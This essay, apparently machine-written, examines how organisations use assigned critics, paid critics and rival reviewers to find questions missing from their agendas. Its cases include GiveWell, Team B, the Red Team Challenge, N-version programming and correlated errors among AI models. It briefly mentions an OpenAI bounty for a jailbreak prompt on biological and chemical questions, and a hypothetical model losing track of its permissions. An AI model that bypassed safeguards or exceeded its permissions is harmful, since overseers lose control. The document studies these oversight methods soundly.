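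In a podcast recorded in March 2026, GiveWell researcher Stephan Guyenet identified these critics as Rafe Meager and Witold Wiecek. Their statistical correction for the bias cut the estimated effect in half. GiveWell had already lowered its estimate by 25% to allow for various possible biases, including this one, but had not tested for it statistically.

The omission is probably related to who took part. All four outside reviewers for vitamin A specialized in nutrition or global health. Two of them answered specific questions and gave no overall opinion of the program, so GiveWell learned less from them about issues it had not asked about.

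The other two, Christine Benn and Kenneth Brown, did give overall opinions, and they disagreed. Brown thought that the supplements were cost-effective where many children lack vitamin A. Benn thought that the possible harms of mass campaigns offset the benefits, and shared an unpublished analysis that found no reduction in deaths when campaigns gave vitamin A alongside vaccines. GiveWell decided not to use her analysis, partly because it was observational, covered only three places and had a margin of error wide enough to include GiveWell's own estimate. An outside expert can bring an objection to an organisation's attention, but the organisation still decides whether it deserves more research.

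GiveWell eventually dealt with publication bias by using only the 11 large trials designed to measure deaths, reasoning that trials of that size would be hard to hide. It also asked two veterans of the field, Keith West and Reynaldo Martorell, whether they knew of any that had gone unpublished, and both were confident that there were none. GiveWell therefore makes no correction for publication bias. Those trials show an average 19% fall in the risk of death, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 27* (2026). GiveWell expects a fall of only 1% to 11% in the places it models today, mainly because fewer children now die of measles and other infections and fewer lack vitamin A. It still rates the program as highly cost-effective.

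This is a reasonable answer to the worry about missing trials, though not a fully independent one. West ran some of the trials and was one of the four reviewers in 2023. In that review he argued that small trials not designed to detect deaths were of little use for this purpose, and GiveWell had considered leaving them out but had not made it a priority. The results of large trials can also take years to reach a journal. The largest trial, DEVTA in India, ended in 2004 and found a fall in deaths of only 4%, too small to distinguish from chance. Its results did not appear in a journal until 2013.

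GiveWell also concluded that it had not talked enough with its outside experts. When it reviewed its grants for iron supplements, three experts worked at the same time as the internal team so that staff could question them along the way. It has since tried using AI systems as reviewers too.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Most of GiveWell's reviewers criticised its research because they were assigned to do so for two weeks. Psychologists and management researchers have studied whether assigned criticism works as well as sincere criticism.

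The simplest form of assigned criticism is the devil's advocate, who attacks a proposed plan without having to offer another. In a related method, dialectical inquiry, someone starts from opposite assumptions and develops a rival plan, and the two sides debate. In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on both methods, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than giving people only an expert's recommendation, the usual alternative in these studies. The results for dialectical inquiry were less clear.

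Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two methods directly in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, giving 25 groups a complicated planning task without a clear solution. Groups with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. This finding is more relevant to what an agenda leaves out than most of the research, since an assumption is often why a question is missing. However, the sample was small, and better assumptions don't guarantee that anyone noticed the one that mattered.

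Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, thinks that devil's advocates are a poor substitute for real dissenters. She describes one of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant believed she was discussing a compensation claim with three other people, but the researchers had written their arguments in advance. Two of the others agreed with her that the compensation should be low. The third also agreed in some groups and argued for a high sum in others. This dissenter always made the same arguments, but some participants believed they reflected the dissenter's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had assigned the position.

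*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) summarises earlier work in which participants listed their thoughts about a case. The devil's advocate seemed mainly to have made them think of further support for the opinion they already held. The paper's own experiment tested whether it would help to know what the devil's advocate really thought. Some participants knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate privately disagreed, and some were not told. Judged by the number and quality of solutions people produced, a sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate.

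Even the advocate who privately agreed with the assigned position did worse. Nemeth argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that this is because people can't really argue with somebody who is playing a role. They may suspect that nothing they say could change the advocate's mind, or that the advocate would drop the argument once the exercise ended.

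These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared devil's advocates mostly with having no critic, while Nemeth compared them with sincere critics. An assigned critic may be better than none and worse than a sincere one. Nemeth also kept the arguments identical, and so could show that sincerity makes a difference by itself. Outside the laboratory, sincere dissenters usually have different arguments too, because they have read other things or done other work. Those different arguments may well matter more than sincerity for finding missing questions.

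GiveWell's staff fall somewhere between the two. They were told to look for faults but had no assigned position to defend, so they could report what they believed. Benn, by contrast, had formed her opinion of vitamin A campaigns before anyone asked her to review them.

### Team B

An organisation that wants sincere critics has to choose people who already disagree with it, and its choice will shape what they find. The best-known case comes from the Cold War, when American intelligence agencies regularly produced a joint estimate of the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. In 1975 a board of outside advisers to the president, some of whom thought the agencies were too relaxed, proposed that an independent group examine the same evidence. The director of the CIA, William Colby, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

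Bush approved three outside panels with access to the same secret information as the government's analysts. Two examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles and Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft. The third, which became known as Team B, considered the Soviet Union's strategic aims. Its chairman was Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, and its members included Paul Nitze, a former senior defence official, and the young Paul Wolfowitz. The organisers deliberately chose people known to take a darker view of Soviet intentions than the agencies did.

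As expected, Team B took a darker view, concluding that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders, like American leaders, saw nuclear weapons chiefly as a way to deter an attack. It also said that the analysts had concentrated on counting weapons and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union intended to do with them.

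That last criticism, about coverage, had some merit. Knowing how many missiles a country has doesn't tell you what its leaders want them for, and analysts who take the answer for granted may never examine it. But Team B's answers were often wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the real number was less than half that. When it found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that such a system might already be in use. Anne Hessing Cahn's *Killing Detente* (1998) criticises the whole exercise at length. A Senate committee that studied the exercise in 1978 complained that the panel represented only part of the range of opinion.

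Pipes replied to the critics in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986). He said the panel was meant to make the strongest case for another reading of the evidence, and nobody had intended it to be balanced. Balance was supposed to come from comparing the panel's case with the agencies' own estimate. Team B's supporters could also point out that the agencies had underestimated the growth of Soviet missile forces for several years in the 1960s, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had argued in 1974, so there was reason to test for complacency.

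Later evidence slightly supports Team B's view of Soviet aims. In the early 1990s John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers and officials for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*. They found that the armed forces had seriously prepared to fight a nuclear war, but that Soviet leaders understood how devastating one would be and wanted to avoid it. The agencies' analysts and Team B had each seen part of this.

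Pipes's defence works for the question Team B raised, since a one-sided panel may be the best way to get a neglected possibility on to the agenda, but it works less well for the panel's conclusions. Readers had two estimates and might reasonably have supposed that the truth lay between them, but Bush had not appointed a third team that thought the agencies exaggerated the threat. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its record and concluded that from 1974 to 1986 the agencies had consistently overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces.

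## Paying outside critics to find what was missed

A year before its internal review, GiveWell offered prizes to outsiders who could show that it should spend its money differently. An organisation that pays for criticism can hear from people it would never have thought to put on a red team. Payment may also bring out criticism that people would otherwise keep to themselves. *Resource for criticisms and red teaming* is a guide for critics of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to the guide, there is probably less good criticism than its value warrants, and many people feel tense about writing it.

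### Designing the offer

The organisation has to decide who may take part. An open call can reach people with unexpected knowledge, but someone has to read every submission. In early 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after receiving many worthless reports written with AI. Picking the critics avoids this problem, but the sponsor's preferences then shape the result, as they did with Team B. Drawing names at random from the qualified applicants is a compromise.

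The sponsor can pay a stipend for the critics' time or a bounty for each fault they find. The psychologist Ruben Arslan offers bounties for mistakes in his own research. His *Bug Bounty Program* lists €10 for a coding error that changes a number in a paper's supplement, €200 for one that changes a conclusion, and €400 for one that changes the main conclusion in the abstract. Anyone who points out a missing citation gets a beer. Arslan admits that a missing citation can be serious, but he based the prices partly on what people can determine objectively, to avoid long arguments.

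A bounty also leaves the sponsor unsure how hard anyone looked for errors. In *Get your research project reviewed by The Red Team*, a post on a statistics blog, Arslan says that he probably hears only from people who find errors, whereas somebody who pays stipends knows how many people looked. Silence is therefore less reassuring after a bounty, because it could mean that nobody looked.

The sponsor must also specify what it will pay for. In 2015 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, offered to pay outsiders for "inputs" to its research (Grace 2015, *Introducing research bounties*). One bounty was for examples of something the group was already studying. Such a bounty is a cheap way to get more evidence on a question, but it doesn't add a question to the agenda.

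Somebody then has to judge the criticism and decide whether to answer it. Arslan judges the reports about his own work, and promises either to pay within two months or to argue that there was no mistake. Critics paid by someone else don't need the researcher's agreement. *Bounty hunters for science* (Said, 2024) describes a scientist who found signs of doctored images in research behind an Alzheimer's drug that had reached trials with 2,000 patients. Short sellers, investors who profit when a company's share price falls, had paid for the scientist's investigation. They had a strong reason to look for faults, but only for ones that would hurt the company.

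### The Red Team Challenge

In May 2020 the psychologist Nicholas Coles and his colleagues let five paid critics examine a paper they were ready to submit to a journal. Their study asked whether smiling itself makes people feel happier or whether they feel happier because somebody has told them it will work. Coles chose Arslan as arbiter because Arslan had been sceptical of his research plans at a conference. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020), two of the organisers, report the results in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*.

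Each critic received $200. The organisers also promised to donate $100 to charity for every new "critical problem", up to $2,000, and to publish the criticism with the authors' responses. They did not offer co-authorship, which would have given critics who wanted the publication a reason not to find anything that made the paper unpublishable.

Twenty-two people applied, and the organisers drew five at random, one each for research on emotion, study design, statistics, computational reproducibility and a "wildcard" category. The critics had three weeks and full access to the materials, data and code. They spent about twelve hours each, according to *Successful test with 'red team' for criticism on research plan* in Cursor, the magazine of Eindhoven University of Technology, so the stipend came to about $17 an hour.

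The critics sent 107 reports. Arslan read them and the authors' responses and concluded that the reports contained 18 unique critical issues. A major issue that might invalidate the paper's inferences earned $100 for charity, a minor problem with reproducing the computations earned $20, and a minor issue that the authors could easily resolve earned $10. The total was $660.

Lakens and Tiokhin count five major errors, but Cursor reports six, with "a few smaller ones". The payments support five. Six major errors would have used $600 and left $60 for the other twelve issues, which would have cost at least $120. Five leave $160, exactly the cost of three issues at $20 and ten at $10. Lakens and Tiokhin mention 19 issues at one point instead of 18, but six major errors would not fit that total either. The confusion may come from the word "critical", which Lakens and Tiokhin use for all 18 issues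 and Cursor uses only for the most serious ones.

Most of the issues were errors or omissions in the work as conceived. The authors had reported a statistical test incorrectly in the supplement and given too little information about the sample. Their power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs, was inadequately designed and described. The minor issues were about running the code and clarifying the procedure.

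The other two major issues come closer to questions the authors should have asked. They were previously unknown limitations of a key manipulation, meaning something the researchers did to participants to create the conditions being compared. Lakens also told Cursor that the people who instructed the participants knew the study's purpose, which can influence the results. Editing the paper could not correct such faults. Coles and his colleagues held it back and began a new study to address some of the criticisms.

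None of the issues that Lakens and Tiokhin list is about whether the study was worth doing. Lubiana (2020), the wildcard critic and a doctoral student in bioinformatics, says in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)* that he did not feel he had to judge whether the work was relevant or novel, since it was obviously important to the people who had hired him. This suited him, because he knew little about psychology and could concentrate on the code. He thought the code was good, but he was being paid and felt he "had to find something". He sent in 11 reports, and Arslan classed one as major.

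By contrast, a major journal had already judged the study not interesting enough, according to Cursor, because other research had established the effect well enough. The journal may have been wrong, but this was the only criticism in the episode that was clearly about the research agenda, and the paid critics had no reason to make it.

Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that the exercise was feasible. It involved one paper, and nobody gave the same paper to ordinary referees for comparison.

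### Contests that paid for new priorities

In the autumn of 2022, GiveWell ran the Change Our Mind contest, asking for critiques of its cost-effectiveness estimates that could change how it allocated money. It received about fifty entries and gave two of them its top prize of $20,000. Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present won one of the prizes with a review of GiveWell's estimate for programs that treat drinking water.

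The other winner was Noah Haber, who criticised the way GiveWell handled uncertainty across all its programs. Suppose ten programs each have a true value of 8 on some scale, the estimates may be up to 3 too high or too low, and GiveWell funds any program with an estimate of 10 or more. It will then fund only programs it has overestimated. More generally, when a funder selects the programs with the best estimates, those programs will tend to be worse than estimated.

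Haber's entry identified a problem with a decision rule that affected the whole agenda, which nobody could have found by checking the individual numbers. The problem was not new to GiveWell, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky had warned in 2011 against taking such estimates literally. GiveWell later began to publish ranges around its main estimates, though it still relied mostly on a single best figure for each program.

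Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, did more to encourage new questions. For its 2022 Cause Exploration Prizes, it asked people to suggest areas of global health and well-being that it should consider funding. Entrants didn't have to show that Open Philanthropy had made a mistake. It offered one prize of $25,000, three of $15,000 and up to 20 of $500, and promised $200 to each of the first 200 people who made a serious attempt.

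More than 150 people entered. Ben Stewart won the top prize for an essay on organophosphate pesticides and other chemicals that may damage the brain. Another prize went to an essay on violence against women and girls. Scientists and campaigners had worked on both subjects for decades, but both were largely missing from Open Philanthropy's agenda, and the contest gave people who knew the subjects a way to point this out. A prize did not commit Open Philanthropy to fund the topic, and the public record of what followed is much less detailed than GiveWell's record of its internal review.

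Effective altruists also ran a general contest for criticism of their movement that year and received more than 300 entries. A health economist who writes as Froolow won one of the top prizes for a review of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model. Froolow found a few minor errors, considered them normal for such a complex model, and paid more attention to unusual choices in its design. The judges were assessing an essay rather than counting errors, so a critic could treat the errors as the least interesting part.

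Similar contests on AI followed. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on the risks and timing of advanced AI. FTX collapsed two months later and the fund's staff resigned, so the contest ended without a result. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest on the same subject in 2023. Quintin Pope's criticism of the evolutionary analogy behind the "sharp left turn" won one of its two $50,000 first prizes.

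More recent offers vary in how much they leave to the critic. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and said it planned to award thousands of dollars for the best alternative scenarios. Anyone writing an alternative has to decide which events matter, and may include some the original left out. OpenAI made a much narrower offer that year, promising $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made its model answer all ten questions in a set about biological and chemical dangers. In January 2026 GiveWell invited outsiders to use AI to criticise its published reports and to send it any critiques it had not considered. *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* describes one response, which reports four critical findings about water treatment. GiveWell's own AI review had already identified one of them, a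 parasite that resists chlorine, though without a verified source or a link to a number in its model.

### Why errors are easier to reward

OpenAI could check an entry to its contest within minutes. If the invented laboratory offered a bounty for faults in its five tests, it could check a badly worded question just as quickly. But if a critic suggested that the model might lose track of its permissions on long jobs, the laboratory would have to run several jobs for days to find out whether this matters. The suggestion is worth far more than the wording error, but it is still only a guess when the payment is due, so critics who know this will look for wording errors.

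A sponsor can reduce this bias by basing payment on how important judges think a question is before anyone researches it, as Open Philanthropy did. The judges then have to guess how the research would turn out, and they may prefer topics that sound plausible to them. It is "harder to red team ideas than operations", according to *Five Red Team Insights Leaders and Practitioners*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. A team that tests a building's security either gets in or doesn't, but a critic of a strategy may never get such a clear result.

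The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that members of a profession often welcome sweeping attacks on it, because nobody in particular has to act on them, but get angry when somebody criticises a specific practice. Another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, objected that the effective altruism contest favoured criticism that accepted the movement's basic assumptions. Both could be right, since a panel might reward a wide-ranging essay without changing anything, yet give no prize to somebody who rejects its whole way of ranking causes.

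### Sponsors who judge their own critics

GiveWell and Open Philanthropy used their own staff to judge criticism of their work. Staff know which decisions are still open and can recognise a point they have already considered. But they are likely to undervalue objections to things they take for granted, which are the objections they most need. GiveWell keeps a public list of its mistakes, where it tries to include preventable ones that taught it lessons and led to meaningful changes. An outsider can propose an addition, but a criticism that GiveWell wrongly rejects would not qualify, because it would not lead to changes.

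Open Philanthropy's contest on AI is some evidence that judges will pay critics who disagree with them. Open Philanthropy was spending heavily on reducing the risks of AI, yet most of the essays it rewarded argued that the danger was smaller or further away than many people in the field believed. The contest doesn't show whether the essays changed what Open Philanthropy funded.

Outside judges are a more reliable remedy. Arslan was a good choice to arbitrate the Red Team Challenge because he already doubted the research. The Future Fund had planned to let independent superforecasters decide some of its prizes, so that a strong argument could win even if the fund's staff didn't accept it. An outside judge can make sure a critic gets paid, but the sponsor still decides whether to act on the criticism.

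Sponsors can also misuse the method. A commenter on the blog post that announced the Red Team Challenge described managers who dislike a research group's finding, hire loyal former colleagues as a "red team", and use the team's report to overrule the finding. An arbiter accepted by both sides would make this harder, as would a promise to publish the criticism and the researchers' reply together.

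### Critics with something to lose

Some of the people best placed to criticise a funder want a grant or a job from it. *Critiques of EA that I want to read*, a list of criticisms for others to develop, begins with a disclaimer that the views are personal, not an employer's. Such disclaimers are routine, and the writer gave lack of time as the reason for not writing the critiques. But Kempner's survey of health researchers found that people can drop a subject for fear of losing money without being told to, and a funder would find it hard to detect this from the entries to its contest.

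The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has published a proposal to address a more extreme version of the problem, scientific fraud, by paying people who expose it. The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines it imposes. Under the proposal, the amount would depend partly on who the whistleblower was, because few graduate students will risk their careers to expose their own supervisor. The same reasoning suggests that a prize of a few hundred dollars will attract critics who have nothing to lose but not those who depend on the sponsor. Neglecting a question doesn't lead to a fine, however, so fines couldn't fund these prizes.

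Anonymity is a cheaper way to protect critics. Arslan offers to give the bounty to charity if somebody reports a mistake anonymously. An anonymous form he had set up earlier brought in only one report, but that report led to a published correction. Critics of an agenda may find it harder to stay anonymous than critics of a statistical test, since a detailed account of what a funder has ignored often reveals who wrote it.

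### Paying for the work that follows

A prize pays somebody to point out a question, but answering it usually costs much more. If Open Philanthropy had split all the prize money it offered evenly among 150 entrants, each would have received about $730. This may be fair for an essay based on existing research, but it wouldn't pay for a survey or a trial. People without savings or an employer who gives them time to write are also less likely to enter, because most of the money goes to a few winners after the work is done.

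Stipends and standing organisations could provide steadier support. After the Red Team Challenge, some of its organisers set up Red Team Market, a service that matched researchers with paid critics and checked the quality of the criticism. In an interview with Hobma and Gaillard for *JOTE in Conversation*, Tiokhin said he wanted it to be a middleman independent of both publishers and funders. He hoped that journals would use it for controversial papers, and that governments and companies would hire critics before basing expensive decisions on research. The service finished some projects and made a small profit, but not enough to employ anyone even part-time. It stopped in 2022 when Tiokhin changed careers and nobody else could take it over.

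Tiokhin now advises a grant-funded program called ERROR, which pays critics to find errors in published papers and can also pay the authors if their paper holds up. Its funding doesn't depend on the researchers under review, and the payment to authors gives them a reason to cooperate. But it has the same limit as Arslan's price list, because a critic who thought a paper had asked the wrong question would have little to report.

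A funder could instead pay in two stages, first a small prize for a promising question and then a grant to find out whether the answer would change a decision. The invented laboratory might give $500 to the person who suggested testing long jobs, then pay for five three-day trials and judge the question on the results. Because the laboratory would still choose which suggestions to test, an outside panel might control part of the budget and spend it on a question the laboratory had rejected.

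## Shared blind spots between rivals, human and AI

An outside panel could fund a question that the laboratory had rejected, but only if somebody had thought of it. Every check that relies on rivals has this limit. Each side can raise questions the other missed, but a question that neither thinks of stays missing, however hard they argue.

Rivals often share a blind spot, a question that all of them miss, usually for a common reason. Adding critics therefore helps less than it would if people overlooked things at random. In that case, a second critic would catch many of the first one's omissions, and a third would catch most of the rest. Both human genome teams left out the same stretches of DNA because their machines had the same limits. Both camps in the Cogitate study approved an experiment based on an unexamined assumption about how long people stay aware of a picture.

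### Estimating what two critics both missed

The overlap between two critics' lists gives a simple estimate of how much both have missed, but its main weakness is that it cannot detect a shared blind spot. Suppose the invented laboratory asks two critics to list separately the important questions missing from its agenda. The first lists 20 and the second 15, with 10 on both lists, so the laboratory now has 25 different questions.

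The second critic found ten of the first critic's 20 questions, which is half. If the second critic finds half of all missing questions, then the 15 on the second list are half of the total, and the total is 30. More generally, if the lists contain *a* and *b* questions and share *m* of them, the second critic has found a fraction *m*/*a* of the first list, and the estimated total is

*b* ÷ (*m*/*a*) = *ab*/*m*.

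If one group lists 20 questions, its rival lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The two lists contain 25 different questions, so an estimated five are on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

The calculation assumes that the critics search independently and that every question is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 30 more missing questions that neither critic can see because both, like the safety team, think only of short sessions. The true total is then 60, but the two lists still have the same lengths and the same ten questions in common, so the estimate is still 30. The laboratory believes it has found 25 out of 30 questions, or 83%, when it has found 25 out of 60, or 42%.

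A large overlap between two critics' lists makes the lists look more complete, whether the critics found every question or only read the same textbook. If each critic lists 20 questions and they agree on 19, the estimated total is about 21. The two lists together already contain 21, so the laboratory might conclude that nothing is left.

The estimate can also be too high. A lawyer and a security engineer might each list 20 questions and have only one in common, which gives an estimate of 400, but they may have looked in different places. Somebody also has to decide when two questions are the same, and that decision changes the estimate. For example, one critic might ask whether the model keeps to its permissions over a long job, and the other whether its work gets worse with time. When the critics have similar backgrounds, the laboratory should treat the estimate as a minimum.

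### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s because some had built safety systems on the assumption that people who work separately make unrelated mistakes. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. All the versions run at once, and the system takes the majority answer.

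Some systems used only two versions. The Airbus A310 had a pair of programs for the flaps and slats on its wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. On railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. These designs are good at catching a mistake in one program, but if both programs make the same mistake, their outputs agree and the check misses it.

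Engineers generally assumed that this would be very rare. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported the first large test of the assumption. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with each other.

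Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. They gave each program a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Then they ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But on some inputs as many as eight failed together. If their failures had been independent, and every program had failed on 1% of inputs, which is more often than any of them did, the chance of eight failing together even once in a million tests would have been only about one in 5,000. In a passage that the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes on his blog, Knight and Leveson reject the assumption of independence for this problem at the 99% confidence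 level.

The students had worked separately on the same problem, but when Knight and Leveson asked which parts had given them the most trouble, their answers were surprisingly similar. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a later analysis by the same team found that a few types of fault caused most of the joint failures.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The result comes from one problem and a group of students, most of whom had little work experience, and it doesn't show that extra versions are useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* mentions later work by Les Hatton, who found that several versions can be usefully more reliable than one even if their failures are not independent. Similarly,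 two critics with partly shared blind spots will probably still find more than one would in most cases.

Knight and Leveson noted that all 28 programs, including the one they used as the standard, might share a fault, which their tests could not have revealed. They thought this very unlikely, and it could only have strengthened their conclusion. Some earlier experiments had a bigger problem, because the researchers assumed that an answer was correct whenever two versions agreed.

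Comparing the programs could not have revealed a fault in their shared specification either. If the specification had omitted a type of missile, every program would have ignored it and they would all have agreed. Rival researchers who share their field's assumptions can likewise agree while overlooking the same thing.

### How many judges a group is worth

People often try to guard against shared mistakes by asking more judges. How much this helps depends on the error correlation, which measures how much two judges tend to be wrong on the same items. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

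Suppose that *N* judges estimate the same quantity and a group takes the average. The spread of one judge's errors has a variance of σ². If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, and the variance of the average is only σ²/*N*. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, fewer errors cancel, and the variance is σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*. The effective number of independent judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable:

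*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview many people from one village, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. This table shows how quickly extra judges stop adding value.

| Error correlation | 3 judges are worth | 10 judges are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
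| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A panel of judges is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent judges, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.7, a thousand judges are equivalent to no more than about one and a half independent ones. Adding one judge with different habits would help more than adding another thousand of the same kind.

The formula leaves out any constant bias that the judges share. Correlation measures how errors vary from item to item, so it isn't affected if every judge scores everything ten points too high, and averaging won't remove that bias. The formula also applies to estimates of a quantity, not to lists of missing questions. But it gives a useful sense of how little a group of similar reviewers can add.

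### AI models that make the same mistakes

If AI models could act as rivals, a laboratory could cheaply set up as many as it wanted. Whether this would help depends on how different the models are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

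On the HELM leaderboard, which covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

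Models that shared a company or an underlying architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. This makes it harder to find several excellent reviewers who disagree. Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark the others' answers. The markers gave credit for wrong answers that matched their own, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves. An AI reviewer might likewise approve an AI researcher's mistake if it would have made the same one.

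In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the forecasting errors of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The correlation between their errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors between 0.1 and 0.3, and concludes that the three models are close to being one forecaster. All three models now have newer successors.

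These correlations probably exaggerate how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Two people who chose between forecasts of 40% and 60% by tossing separate coins would both be too low whenever the answer was "yes" and too high whenever it was "no". If half of the answers were "yes", their errors would have a correlation of 0.96, even though their forecasts were unrelated. The human figure is a fair comparison only if it comes from similar questions and the same definition of an error.

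Spiro also compared the models' average bias with that of human forecasters in each of five subject areas. On questions settled before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models learned people's biases from their writing. But this correlation rests on just five areas, and the resemblance disappeared on later questions, though there were only 60 of them. If the models did inherit human biases, adding them to a human team would widen its view less than their different origins suggest.

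Rival human teams might also become more alike if they all consult the same AI models. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. People's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but this could be because people's forecasts were becoming more accurate in general. The sample was too small to rule out a modest influence from the models, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, so they may be less likely than others to defer to a chatbot.

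Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) applied the formula for the effective number of judges to AI in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They created small markets in which ten copies of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, while a single copy was right 70.2% of the time. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies performed about equally well, and the effective number of forecasters stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

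Mixing models helped a little. Across four small models from different developers, the error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues also gave ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or specialist, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without any clear loss of accuracy.

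They trace much of the similarity to preference optimization, which trains a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The models were much weaker than the best ones available in 2026, and all the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may make models look more alike than they are. Each question also had only two possible answers, so any two models that were both wrong had to agree. Still, almost every developer uses some form of this training, so it may make models from rival companies more similar than their initial training text alone would.

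### How much agreement is too much

Models can also fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose that half the questions in an exam are easy and half are hard, and that each of two models gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Each is wrong half the time, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 25% of the questions. In fact, both are wrong on

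0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9) = 41%,

and the error correlation is 0.64. Yet among the easy questions, one model's mistakes tell you nothing about the other's, and the same is true among the hard ones.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make this objection to earlier measurements in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Garg also worked on the 2025 study of correlated errors. The three reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. After they allowed for difficulty, the apparent similarity between AI models shrank considerably, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

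A second experiment by Jo and colleagues points to more similarity between the models than this result might suggest. They began with only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, and found almost no similarity. The similarity among those models appeared as they added models from other developers. This happened because nobody can observe difficulty directly, so the method counts a question as hard if most of the models get it wrong. If all the models come from one company and share a weakness, the method attributes their errors to the difficulty of the questions.

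They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions and models can explain any pattern of agreement without assuming a connection between the models. Someone therefore has to choose what counts as ordinary agreement, and a different choice can reverse the conclusion. The two critics' lists pose the same problem. The laboratory can judge what is hard to see only from what its critics saw, so if the critics all share a weakness, their lists won't reveal it.

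If ten AI reviewers vote on whether an experiment is sound and all fail on the hard cases, the vote is wrong on those cases whatever the reason. The reason matters more when the laboratory decides how to respond. A reviewer with a different background might help if the models share a weakness from their training, but if the cases are hard for everybody, the laboratory probably needs a better experiment.

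### From wrong answers to missing questions

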